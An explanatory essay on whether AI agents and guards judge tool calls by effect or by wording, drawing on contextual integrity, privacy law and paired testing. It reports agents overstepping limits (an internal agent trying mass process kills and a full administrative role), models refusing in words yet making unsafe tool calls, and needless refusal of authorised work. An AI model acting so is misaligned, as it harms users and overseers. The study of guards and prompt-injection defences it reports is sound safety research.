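# Do AI agents judge actions by their effects or by their wording?

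## How the wording of a request can part from its effect

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email program, a file store or a command line. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which offers many ways to ask for the same result. Suppose an agent answers an office worker's email, and the mailbox holds a payroll message that contains a colleague's salary. A contractor who has no business knowing the salary could ask the agent to state it, forward the message, summarise the message with the figures included, or copy it to a folder the contractor can open. Most of these requests use verbs that are common in office work, but granting any of them would reveal the salary to the contractor.

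The effect of an action is the change it makes in the world, including who ends up with which information. An agent that judged the four requests by their effect would give them all the same answer. The surface form of a request is its wording, and an agent that judged by surface form might refuse to state the number and then forward the whole email. We can only find out which description fits today's agents by running experiments. The answer matters more as companies let agents work for hours without a person checking each step.

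### From a request to a tool call

The word "agent" covers many designs. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, use a minimal one, an ordinary chat model that receives a list of tools along with the user's message and can reply with text or a tool call. A tool call is a structured instruction the model uses to make a program do something. It contains a tool's name and some arguments. A call to an email tool, for instance, might include an address and the text to send. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to outside programs, each tool has a unique name and a schema describing it, and the model picks which tool to use.

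Most tasks take several calls. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes the model's input at step t as a context with three parts: the system instruction that defines the tools, the user's task, and the history of earlier actions with their results. The model produces an action from this context, a program runs it, the result is added to the history, and the cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished or runs out of steps. In the salary example, the agent might search the mailbox, open the payroll message, and then call a forwarding tool with the message's identifier and the contractor's address. That last call doesn't contain the salary, so anyone who read only its text would find nothing secret in it.

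Between a request and its effect, the model decides whether to comply, which tool to call and what arguments to give it. In many systems, a guard, which is a model or program, then approves or blocks the call before it runs.

A model can refuse a harmful request in words and still carry it out through a tool call. Gupta and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests, each in a plain chat version and in versions that gave the model tools. The models refused between 44% and 76% of the chat versions. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call once ordinary tools were available. Two features of the design make this result a little harder to interpret. The tool versions named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the means to act. Some of the scoring rules also depended on wording,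 counting a call as unsafe when its arguments contained terms such as "bypass". Still, a simpler count in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) supports the finding, since 33.6% of the harmful calls that models made came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn.

One well-documented guard is part of the "auto mode" of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. The agent can read files and make edits inside the project without review, while a separate model checks riskier calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this guard receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the guard to approve a call, and it removes the results that tools return because attackers can hide instructions there. The second removal would limit the guard in the salary example,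 where it would see an address and a message identifier but not the text of the email.

Anthropic's written rules require the guard to judge an action by its "real-world impact" rather than its "surface text". If the agent writes commands into a file and then runs the file, the guard has to assess the commands, even if the instruction to run the file looks harmless. Anthropic evidently saw a risk that a guard would judge by the wording instead.

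### Why a model might lean on the words

Developers teach models to refuse by example. In refusal training they collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model until it produces refusals for such requests. They usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model does not refuse everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

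L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, helpful answer),

where ℓ measures how far the model is from giving the desired response and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the refusals. Effects appear nowhere in this formula. The training rewards any feature of the text that separates the harmful pile from the harmless one, and a word that turns up mostly in the harmful pile is an easy feature to find.

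The harmful requests also contain a good deal of harmless language. One of Xue and colleagues' examples asks for help making a fake testimonial video with actors who pose as customers. Asking for help and making a video are both harmless, but training pairs them with a refusal. To test the effect of such language, Xue and colleagues had another model remove the harmful part of the training requests, then gave the harmless remainders to a version of Llama 3 whose makers had removed its original refusals. The model refused 3.6% of them before refusal training and 71.4% after training with α at 0.2. When the remainders were furthest from the original text, the figure fell to 45.4%. Those rewrites dropped some of the content as well as the wording, so the fall cannot be attributed to wording alone. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a compatible account, in which a training step that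 makes refusal of a toxic prompt more likely also strongly affects prompts that merely look toxic. Refusals of the latter rose above 20%.

A cleaner test comes from a neighbouring problem. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, and developers train models and filters to reject it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state the worry in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. Let φ(x) be a surface feature of a text x, such as the presence of the word "override", and let z be its training label, "attack" or "benign". If

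I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent of x; z),

then a model can fit the labels by watching for the feature and ignoring the intent. To check, the researchers took harmless texts that contained words typical of attacks and deleted those words. One commercial filter's false alarms dropped from 53.9% to 23.8%, and another's from 11.5% to 1.7%. A third filter rejected about 87% of the texts with or without the words, so whatever was wrong with it lay elsewhere.

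Examples of privacy violations in an agent's training data probably contain many requests to "reveal" or "tell me" a secret, while requests to forward, summarise or share a file probably appear mostly as routine work. A model trained on such data could learn to treat "reveal" as riskier than "forward" without learning to consider who would end up with the information. This is a hypothesis. Training data with many examples of harmful forwarding and harmless revealing would weaken the shortcut, and a large model may work out consequences that its refusal examples didn't state.

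*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more like a plain demand. To address this problem, OpenAI moved to a reward for GPT-5 that multiplies the answer's helpfulness score by its safety score, so an unsafe answer scores zero however innocent the question looked. This method judges the output instead of the request, which suits a chatbot well. But an agent's output may be a one-line forwarding call, whose text can be as innocent as that of the request.

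### Two kinds of error

A model or guard that judges an action by its wording may allow a harmful action because the description sounds mild, as when a request to "forward the email" would reveal someone's salary. It may also block a harmless action because the description sounds alarming, as when a programmer asks to "kill" a process, which only means stopping a running program.

The second error has been studied for longer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions worded like dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits. For example, it includes both "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed a violent word in an explicitly safe setting, such as a video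 game. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe questions, so the fault was already far from universal.

Needless refusals have nearly disappeared on the older tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google prompts from ten public benchmarks, including XSTest, in August 2026. The study found the classic tests of needless refusal "close to saturated", with little room left for improvement. XSTest had been public for three years, so developers had time to tune their models against it. Needless refusals persist in specialist subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of a set of biology prompts written as legitimate research requests, while several others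 refused almost nothing across the whole benchmark. Because the models received identical prompts, the differences seem to result from how each developer trained its model rather than from the subject itself.

The two errors do not always trade off against each other, because training can make a model both miss more attacks and refuse more harmless text. Li and Zhao compared small open models before and after training against prompt injection, using attacks that avoided the usual trigger words and harmless technical documents that contained them. One defence cut a Llama 3 model's detection of the attacks from 82.7% to 37.4% and raised its refusals of the harmless documents from zero to 70.5%. Reliance on keywords would produce this pattern. However, the harmless set had only 61 documents, and the same defence made a Mistral model slightly better at detecting attacks, so it does not always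 cause both errors.

These tests all concern requests or documents, whereas *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests the moment just before an action. Each of its 106 written scenarios gives a model a request, a proposed action and the available evidence, and the model must choose whether to proceed or hold. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, using models available by early June 2026, the models wrongly held 28.1% of the authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones. In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients by a method that a legal check has found unlawful, and all 30 combinations held the action. In a similar-looking scenario, the agent is about to send a single notice with signed legal authority, and 24 of the 30 held that too.

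Models scored 34.6 points lower on the look-alikes than on the notorious incidents they resemble, but the benchmark's makers set the right answers themselves. When they scored both sets by the majority view of three other raters, the gap shrank to about 4 points, so some of the "authorised" actions were evidently debatable. I therefore don't think this proves that models react to how a case looks. The low figure for unsafe approvals also needs careful interpretation, because evidence that openly calls a method unlawful is very different from harm described in mild words.

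The standard measures of a guard's errors are the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It also reported that the guard missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, though this is a small sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard had recognised the danger, such as a deletion, but had misjudged whether the user had really consented to it.

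### What counts as an effect

The main effect considered here is disclosure, in which someone comes to know or hold information. The others are deletion, payment and access, in which an agent destroys a file, sends money, or lets a person or program do things it could not do before. In each case, the wording of a command reveals less about its effect than it seems to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs in progress. In that case, the alarming verb matched the effect. The same account notes that sending code to a repository "can be routine or an exfiltration depending on where it lands", and Anthropic now has its guard check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before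 the code is sent. The phrase "give access" would cover both the assigned and the attempted action in another case, where an agent assigned to set up read-only access to billing records tried to use a role with full administrative control.

One remedy would be for toolmakers to declare their tools' effects. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets them mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or able to reach outside systems. The standard treats these marks as hints, which a careless or dishonest maker can get wrong. Even an accurate mark describes only the tool in general. It can show that an email-forwarding tool reaches outside systems, but not that a particular email contains a salary and is addressed to a contractor.

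Whether an effect is acceptable also depends on authority, meaning what the user has permitted the agent to do. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, treat this as the central issue. In their account, an action oversteps when it exercises authority the user did not grant. They argue that no amount of refusal training can teach a model to respect that limit, because the grant is absent from the text the model reads. That seems too strong as a general claim, since users often do say what they permit, and Anthropic's guard reads their messages for that purpose. But the guard's misses show that permission is hard to infer from those messages. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

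The same applies to disclosure. It is ordinary business for the payroll department to tell an employee their salary, but a breach if the contractor receives the same figure. An adequate description of the effect therefore has to include whose information it is, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it, and on what condition.

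## Contextual integrity: describing a disclosure by who learns what

Those five items come from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s. The theory separates privacy from secrecy. People object when information travels in a way that breaks the norms of the setting it came from. Few people mind when patients describe their symptoms to doctors or employers send salary figures to tax offices, but they do mind when a doctor tells a patient's employer about the patient's illness.

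### The theory and its five parameters

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. US law protected privacy mainly through three principles: limit intrusion by government agents, restrict access to sensitive information, and keep outsiders away from private spaces (Radics, 2009, *Privacy in Context*, lecture slides). A supermarket that tracks purchases with a loyalty card may violate none of these. It is a private company, grocery lists are rarely sensitive, and customers walk in by choice. Nissenbaum argued that such tracking can still violate privacy, because every setting has its own norms for gathering information and passing it on.

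The 2004 article divided these norms into two kinds. Norms of appropriateness determine which information fits a setting, and norms of distribution determine how it may pass from one party to another. Breaking either kind violates privacy, as Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains. Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2010) rejects the idea that privacy is a right to control personal information or to restrict access to it. What people care about most, on the book's account, is that information flows appropriately. An information flow is the passing of information about someone from a sender to a recipient under some condition, and the mature theory describes it with five parameters:

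- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it concerns
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it passes

The transmission principle is the least familiar of these. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues) gives confidentiality, consent, notice and reciprocity as examples. Reciprocity applies between friends, who expect to hear confidences as well as share them. According to a magazine article quoted in *Economist on Contextual Integrity* (Zimmer, 2007), information can also pass in a commercial exchange or because the recipient has a legal right to it.

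Norms describe people by their roles. A patient may tell a doctor about a rash because the doctor is treating the patient, but the same doctor might have no claim to the information as a neighbour. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) stress in *Position* that an analysis will be inconclusive unless it specifies all five parameters. For example, "The clinic sent out a patient's test results" could describe good medical care or a scandal, depending on who received the results and why.

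The theory also includes a test for new practices, which Shvartzshnaider and Duddu break into four steps. An analyst identifies the information flows the practice creates, identifies the setting's established norms, and checks whether the flows depart from those norms. If they do, the analyst asks whether the new flows are acceptable anyway, considering who gains and who loses, how the practice affects values such as fairness and democracy, and whether it helps or harms the purposes of the setting.

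A doctor might install an AI agent to read and summarise patients' emails. If patients expected only the doctor to read them, the agent creates an information flow that departs from the norm. The doctor saves time and patients may get faster replies, but patients also bear the risk of a leak. Some might stop mentioning embarrassing symptoms, which would undermine the purpose of medicine. Whether the flow is acceptable would probably depend on what else the agent can do with the emails. An analyst can use the test to list what to find out, but still has to use judgement to weigh the findings.

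### A norm written as a formula

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed parts of the theory in logic, with Nissenbaum as a co-author. Their model keeps a record, k, of who knows what. Each entry names a person who knows something, the person it concerns, and the type of information. When a recipient p₂ gets a message m, the record changes as follows (the form is from Radics's outline of the model, with one letter changed):

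k′ = k ∪ ({p₂} × content(m))

Here content(m) is the set of facts in the message, each a pair of a person and a type of information. The sign × attaches the recipient to every pair, ∪ adds the results to the old record, and k′ is the new record. If the contractor from the earlier example receives the payroll message, k′ includes the entry (contractor, colleague, salary). The equation has no term for the verb in the request or for the tool that delivered the message. The model also has rules for inferring one type of information from another, so a message that contains only a date of birth can also give the recipient an age.

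Norms then limit which messages people may send. A positive norm permits a flow that meets some condition, and a negative norm forbids any flow that fails to meet one. US health privacy law contains both. A clinic may disclose health information for treatment, which is a positive norm, but with some exceptions it may disclose psychotherapy notes only with the patient's authorisation, which is a negative one. Datta and colleagues, whose first author also worked on the 2006 model, combine the two kinds like this:

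(φ₁⁺ ∨ … ∨ φₙ⁺) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ … ∧ φₘ⁻)

Each φ⁺ is a positive norm that applies to the flow, and each φ⁻ is a negative one. The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A flow is acceptable if it satisfies at least one of the positive norms and all of the negative ones.

The 2006 model used temporal logic, which handles statements about before and after, because many norms concern the order of events. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, gives an example from US financial law. A bank that shares a customer's private details with an unaffiliated company has to notify the customer, but the notice can come before or after the sharing. Datta and colleagues' later version writes the times out explicitly, which makes a norm easier to read. This is their simplified norm for health information:

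∀ p₁, p₂, m, q, t, τ: ( send(p₁, p₂, m, τ) ∧ tagged(m, q, t) ) ⊃

¬attr_in(t, phi)

∨ ( inrole(p₂, doctorOf(q), τ) ∧ purp(m, treatment) )

∨ ∃τ′ ( τ′ < τ ∧ consents(q, sendaction(p₁, p₂, (q, t)), τ′) )

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀ p₁, p₂, m, q, t, τ | for every sender p₁, recipient p₂, message m, subject q, type of information t and time τ |
| send(p₁, p₂, m, τ) | p₁ sends m to p₂ at time τ |
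| tagged(m, q, t) | m carries a label showing that it contains information of type t about q |
| ⊃ | if the part before this sign is true, the part after it must be true |
| ¬attr_in(t, phi) | t is not a kind of protected health information (phi) |
| inrole(p₂, doctorOf(q), τ) | p₂ is q's doctor at time τ |
| purp(m, treatment) | the purpose of the message is treatment |
| ∃τ′ (τ′ < τ ∧ …) | there is an earlier time τ′ at which the rest holds |
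| consents(q, sendaction(p₁, p₂, (q, t)), τ′) | at τ′, q agrees that p₁ may send this information to p₂ |

Under this rule, anyone who sends a person's health information must either send it to that person's doctor for treatment or already have the person's consent. The rule includes all five parameters, with the purpose and the consent as transmission principles. Sharing, forwarding and summarising would all count as "send".

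However, the formula depends on correct labels. Datta and colleagues assume that the sender labels every message with the kinds of information it contains. If a message has no label, the "if" part of the formula is false and the message passes, whatever is in it. An AI agent forwarding an email by its identifier would have to open the email, notice that it contains a diagnosis and label it before the formula could block the message.

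Some conditions cannot be checked automatically even when the labels are right. In Datta and colleagues' system, only a human expert can decide a message's purpose, so they allow a statement to be true, false or unknown. Their program settles what it can from an organisation's records and lists the conditions it could not settle. They suggest also running it on a planned action, so that a person learns beforehand whether the action complies with the policy, violates it, or depends on conditions that still need checking. Being able to report that a condition still needs checking would be valuable in a guard, because most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own guard came from misjudging consent.

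### Four requests that create the same flow

Suppose someone emails a shop to ask for a refund and includes a bank account number. The rest of the email is a routine question about the refund policy. An AI agent manages this person's mailbox, and a stranger with no connection to the refund asks the agent to share the number, forward the email, summarise the email with the payment details included, or add the email to a folder the stranger can open. The mailbox owner doesn't know about the request. The first four rows of the table describe what happens to the account number if the agent complies. Each of the last three rows changes one parameter.

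| Action | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Transmission principle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the number | Owner's agent | Stranger | Owner | Bank account number | On request, without consent | Refuse |
| Forward the email | Owner's agent | Stranger | Owner | Bank account number | On request, without consent | Refuse |
| Summarise the email | Owner's agent | Stranger | Owner | Bank account number | On request, without consent | Refuse |
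| Add the email to a folder | Owner's agent | Stranger | Owner | Bank account number | On request, without consent | Refuse |
| Forward the email to the shop | Owner's agent | Shop | Owner | Bank account number | On request, without consent | Allow |
| Forward the email with the number redacted | Owner's agent | Stranger | Owner | Question about refund policy | On request, without consent | Allow |
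| Forward the email after the owner agrees | Owner's agent | Stranger | Owner | Bank account number | On request, with consent | Allow |

The first four rows match in every parameter, so the same norm applies to all of them. The shop may have the number again because the owner already gave it to the shop for the refund. Redaction works here because the remaining text is harmless. If the email also contained the owner's home address, disclosing the address would be a separate flow with its own row, and the agent should probably refuse that too. Forwarding an email can therefore reveal more than stating the number does, even though both actions disclose the number in the same way.

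Some changes to a parameter should not change the verdict. If the shop's own agent sent the number to the stranger, the sender would be different but the disclosure would be just as bad. An agent therefore has to know which changes matter under the norms of the setting, not just notice that something has changed.

The stranger's messages contain little of the information needed to fill in the table. To fill in the row for the folder, the agent has to find out who can open the folder and what the email contains. To distinguish the last row from the second, it has to know whether the owner really agreed. Some developers have tried using language models to fill in the parameters while an agent works. Contextual integrity supplies the columns, but an agent will still get the wrong answer if it enters "office folder" under "recipient" instead of the people who can open the folder.

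### How the law defines disclosure

Lawmakers have faced a similar problem, because people can get around a rule against "publishing" or "sending" information by describing what they did with another verb. For US health privacy, eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions* counts an organisation as disclosing information if it releases or transfers the information to an outsider, gives an outsider access to it, or divulges it "in any manner". Giving access covers the folder in the table, whether or not the stranger ever opens it. Under this definition, a nurse who copies a record into another folder on the hospital's own system discloses it only if an outsider can open that folder.

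The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates "processing", which includes collecting, storing and erasing data as well as disclosing it. Article 4(2), reproduced in *General provisions*, defines processing as any operation on personal data and lists "disclosure by transmission, dissemination or otherwise making available" as an example.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered how far that catch-all extends in *Endemol Shine Finland Oy* (2024). Endemol Shine Finland, a television producer, had orally asked a Finnish district court for information about any criminal proceedings against a participant in one of its competitions. Finnish law restricted the release of personal data from public registers as copies, printouts or electronic files, but the restriction did not mention speech. The district court refused, and the company appealed, arguing that disclosing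 information aloud is not processing. The Court of Justice disagreed, because the words "any operation" and "such as" make the list of examples open-ended. It also held that letting people avoid the regulation by speaking instead of writing would be "manifestly incompatible" with its purpose.

The form of a disclosure can still matter in EU law. The GDPR covers speech, which is non-automated processing, only if the data belong to a filing system or are meant for one. The data in this case appeared to come from a court's register, so this limit made no difference, but gossip from memory might fall outside the regulation.

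Both legal texts treat whether a disclosure has occurred and whether it is lawful as separate questions. Under the GDPR, for example, processing needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a contract. The table similarly uses five parameters to describe a flow and then a norm to determine the verdict. But an act can be legal and still violate someone's privacy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give the example of photographing a stranger on a train.

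### Objections to the theory and to its use for language models

The bank account example was easy because hardly anyone thinks strangers should have other people's account numbers. It is harder to decide whether an agent should tell a manager that an employee is missing a meeting for a hospital appointment. Workplaces and countries differ on such matters, and often nobody has written the norm down. In *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons*, Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe combine the theory with a framework for analysing how communities govern shared resources, to explain why communities react differently to information flows. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that researchers, governments and companies deliberate together about the norms. Both proposals are sensible, but neither helps an agent that has to answer an email the same day.

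Researchers can test whether an agent is consistent across wordings even when the norm is disputed. Telling a manager that someone is absent for a hospital appointment and forwarding the email that gives this reason provide the manager with the same information. Whatever the right policy on hospital appointments is, an agent that refuses to do one and agrees to do the other, with everything else equal, has made a mistake. Researchers need the norm only to determine which of the two answers was wrong.

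Another objection is that the theory favours custom. If privacy means following established norms, any new practice looks like a violation, while old ones look acceptable even when they are unjust. Radics lists this objection with a reply, that the existing and proposed norms can be compared by their effects on values such as autonomy, equality and the prevention of harm. Nissenbaum (2013), in *Contextual Integrity*, likewise ties the ideal to norms that promote the purposes and values of their setting, so a norm that fails to promote them no longer deserves respect. For instance, some countries require doctors to report certain diseases to the authorities, a breach of confidence that patients may dislike but that serves public health.

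With this reply, the theory no longer has to defend every custom, but the hard cases now depend on moral and political argument that the formulas above don't include. In practice an agent will mostly have to follow existing norms and leave reforming them to people. That seems a reasonable default for an assistant, since its user can correct an overcautious refusal more easily than an improper disclosure.

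The theory has become popular with computer scientists, perhaps too easily. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* reports that scientists who discuss it show varying levels of comprehension, "but no dissenters". Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, who support the theory, examined nine works that applied it to language models and found that none of them did so fully. They used four tenets, drawn from Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*:

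| Tenet | Works that met it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Privacy is the appropriate flow of information | 1 |
| Appropriate flows conform to the norms of a social setting | 0 |
| Five parameters define a flow | 7 |
| The test for new practices determines whether the norms themselves are legitimate | 0 |

Most of the nine works replaced appropriate flow with something easier to measure. Several treated privacy as data minimisation, which means sharing only what a task requires. The two standards often lead to the same decision, but a colleague's salary could be relevant to a contractor's budget estimate and still be inappropriate to share with the contractor. Other works took their norms from statutes or surveys. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys as a starting point, but argue that a survey measures preferences, and that a norm can rightly override the preferences of the people it affects,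 as disease reporting does.

The problem extends beyond language models. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) observe in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that researchers who study how people use computers tend to identify appropriate flows without applying the full framework to evaluate them.

Newer tests of AI agents describe information flows better than earlier ones did, but they have improved less on where the norms come from. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) links three kinds of failure to the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses all five parameters to build pairs of scenarios in which sharing the same image is appropriate in one and inappropriate in the other. However, a language model wrote the scenarios, so the appropriateness labels came from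 the model. When Wang and Zhang had people rate 50 of the stories, the majority agreed with the automated check of appropriateness in 92% of cases. This is good evidence that the labels match common opinion, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would still distinguish common opinion from a norm.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say such tests still have value, but they ask researchers to claim less, for example by reporting that a system minimises data instead of claiming that it preserves contextual integrity. The five parameters provide most of what is needed to judge whether an agent responds to effects or to wording, and most of the nine studies specified them properly. However, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also found that none of the nine controlled for how questions were phrased, which is a more important gap here. In their earlier work, models changed their judgements of the same information flow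 when the question was paraphrased, so the judgements in these nine studies may partly reflect the phrasing.

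## When two differently worded requests count as the same action

If a model changes its verdict when a question is paraphrased, and both versions describe the same action, the wording has influenced the verdict. "Forward the email" and "summarise the email" can both reveal a colleague's salary to a contractor, but forwarding also sends any attachments, which a summary might omit. To test an agent or guard fairly, testers therefore need to know which pairs of requests deserve the same verdict.

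### Invariance and sensitivity

Let x be a case to decide, consisting of a request or tool call and its circumstances, and let f(x) be the verdict, either "allow" or "block". Let g be a rewriting that changes the wording of x but preserves its effect and the authority the user has granted. Invariance requires

f(g(x)) = f(x).

Let h be a change to the effect or the authority that alters the right verdict, such as making the contractor the recipient instead of the payroll department. Sensitivity requires

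f(h(x)) ≠ f(x).

A change that leaves the right verdict alone, such as swapping one outsider for another, doesn't count as h.

A guard that blocks every call is perfectly invariant but has no sensitivity, and one that reversed its verdict whenever a character changed would have the opposite problem. Passing both tests doesn't prove a guard correct, because one that got every verdict backwards would also pass. So testers need to know the right answer for at least some cases.

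Training for invariance can also damage sensitivity. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. Developers had trained classifiers to ignore small changes, assuming these leave the digit the same. But changing 20 pixels could turn a 3 into what people read as a 5, and overly invariant classifiers still labeled it a 3. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change up to a certain size. On images that the researchers altered by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time.

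A small edit to a request can matter just as much, for example if it inserts "not" or changes one letter of an address. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that building a reliable measure of similarity is as hard as solving the original task. If a measure always placed inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different ones, anyone with one labelled example of each answer could classify a new input correctly by finding the nearest example. Testers therefore can't establish that two requests to an agent are equivalent by checking how alike the sentences look.

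### Testing in pairs

Paired testing came to language processing from software engineering. Programmers often don't know the correct output for a given input, but they may know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built this idea into a method called CheckList and tried it on programs that classify text as positive or negative. Their invariance tests made changes that should not affect the rating, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a message to an airline. Google's commercial program failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped locations. Their directional tests made changes that should move the rating in only one direction, if at all. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its rating more positive, yet Google's program failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases.

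Neither kind of test requires a correct label for the original message, so both remain usable where people dispute a privacy norm.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) focused on sensitivity in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They asked experts to make small edits that change the right answer, such as replacing "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" with "before she was picked". A model counts as consistent on a set only if it answers every version correctly. Across ten existing datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited examples than on the originals. The XSTest pair "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" also differs by a small change in wording that changes the right response.

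Gardner and colleagues note that such tests can reveal a failure but can't confirm success, because nobody can write every relevant edit. An agent that handles "forward" and "summarise" consistently might still fail on "add to a shared folder".

### Flips that the wording did not cause

Paired tests usually measure a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the verdict changes. But models sometimes change a verdict even when the input stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), language models judged repeatedly which of the same two answers was better. Many questions produced no flips, but GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate on one question was 56%. A study of wording therefore needs a baseline, such as the flip rate across identical reruns or after a trivial edit.

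Suppose a tester gives a guard 1,000 tool calls, then a reworded version of each, then a copy of each original with added spaces.

| Version compared with the original | Verdicts that change | Allow to block | Block to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Added spaces | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Difference | 60 | 55 | 5 |

The flip rate is 9% for the rewording and 3% for the spaces, so the estimated effect of wording is 6 percentage points. If the two kinds of flip occur independently, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points either way. The rewording mostly made this guard stricter, so it blocked more calls. If the 90 flips had split evenly between the two directions, the total blocked would have stayed the same, and a tester who looked only at that total would have missed the problem.

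The tester also needs a sensitivity test. Suppose the guard receives another 1,000 pairs in which the recipient changes from someone entitled to the information to an outsider, so the guard's verdict should change. If the verdict changes in 850 pairs, the other 150 are errors.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, show how much a baseline can matter. They studied language models that read a record of an agent's behaviour and a written safety policy, then judged whether the behaviour was safe. The researchers reworded the policy and calculated

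excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate on identical reruns.

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. That figure alone would make it look like the least stable of the four main models, but it also changed 6.8% of its verdicts on identical reruns. The difference was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When the same study replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, almost always from unsafe to safe, so the models were not simply ignoring the policy.

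The best baseline copies every part of the edit except the part under study. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote tool calls as code, which required adding a code-running tool to the list the guard received. One baseline added a space to the original call, and another added the new tool but left the call unchanged. Li and colleagues used a similar control in their study of prompt-injection defences, which often learn surface cues. They inserted a word typical of attacks into one copy of a harmless prompt and a neutral technical term of similar length into another.

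### When wording should count

A verb can express consent, purpose, scope or urgency, and an agent that ignored these would ignore part of its instructions. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes an organisation that permits an agent to read, export, create and delete records. A user who asks the agent to "show" last month's records has given it no reason to export or delete them. The paper writes this rule as

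P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a),

where P_session(u) is what the agent may do under request u, P_static(a) is what the organisation permits application a to do in general, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The user's words can narrow the agent's authority but cannot widen it.

A few words can also establish consent or purpose. A patient who writes "send my results to my sister" has consented to the disclosure, but a receptionist who asks the agent to send them has not consented on the patient's behalf. Adding "for her treatment" to a request can make a disclosure to a doctor appropriate. Urgency seldom gives the requester more authority, but it can make waiting more harmful, as when someone asks an agent to cancel a stolen password.

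Who sends a request matters as well as how it is worded. A stranger may write "the owner has agreed" when the owner has not. In *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect permissions, the system's instructions list what the sender may read or change. Under those instructions, written claims of extra access do not change the list.

Wording should therefore count as evidence about effect and authority, and should have no further influence once both are known. If e(x) is the effect and A(x) the granted authority, an ideal decision has the form

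f(x) = F(e(x), A(x)).

An agent in use rarely knows both and has to infer them partly from the wording. A tester who wants to study the agent's judgement rather than its guesses should supply the missing facts in both versions of the request.

### Deciding whether a pair is equivalent

Testers can check a pair with the following procedure.

1. Keep the circumstances the same, including the user, the earlier messages, the files, the tools and everyone's access rights.
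2. Carry out both versions in identical copies of a test system. Record every message sent, file changed, payment made and permission granted.
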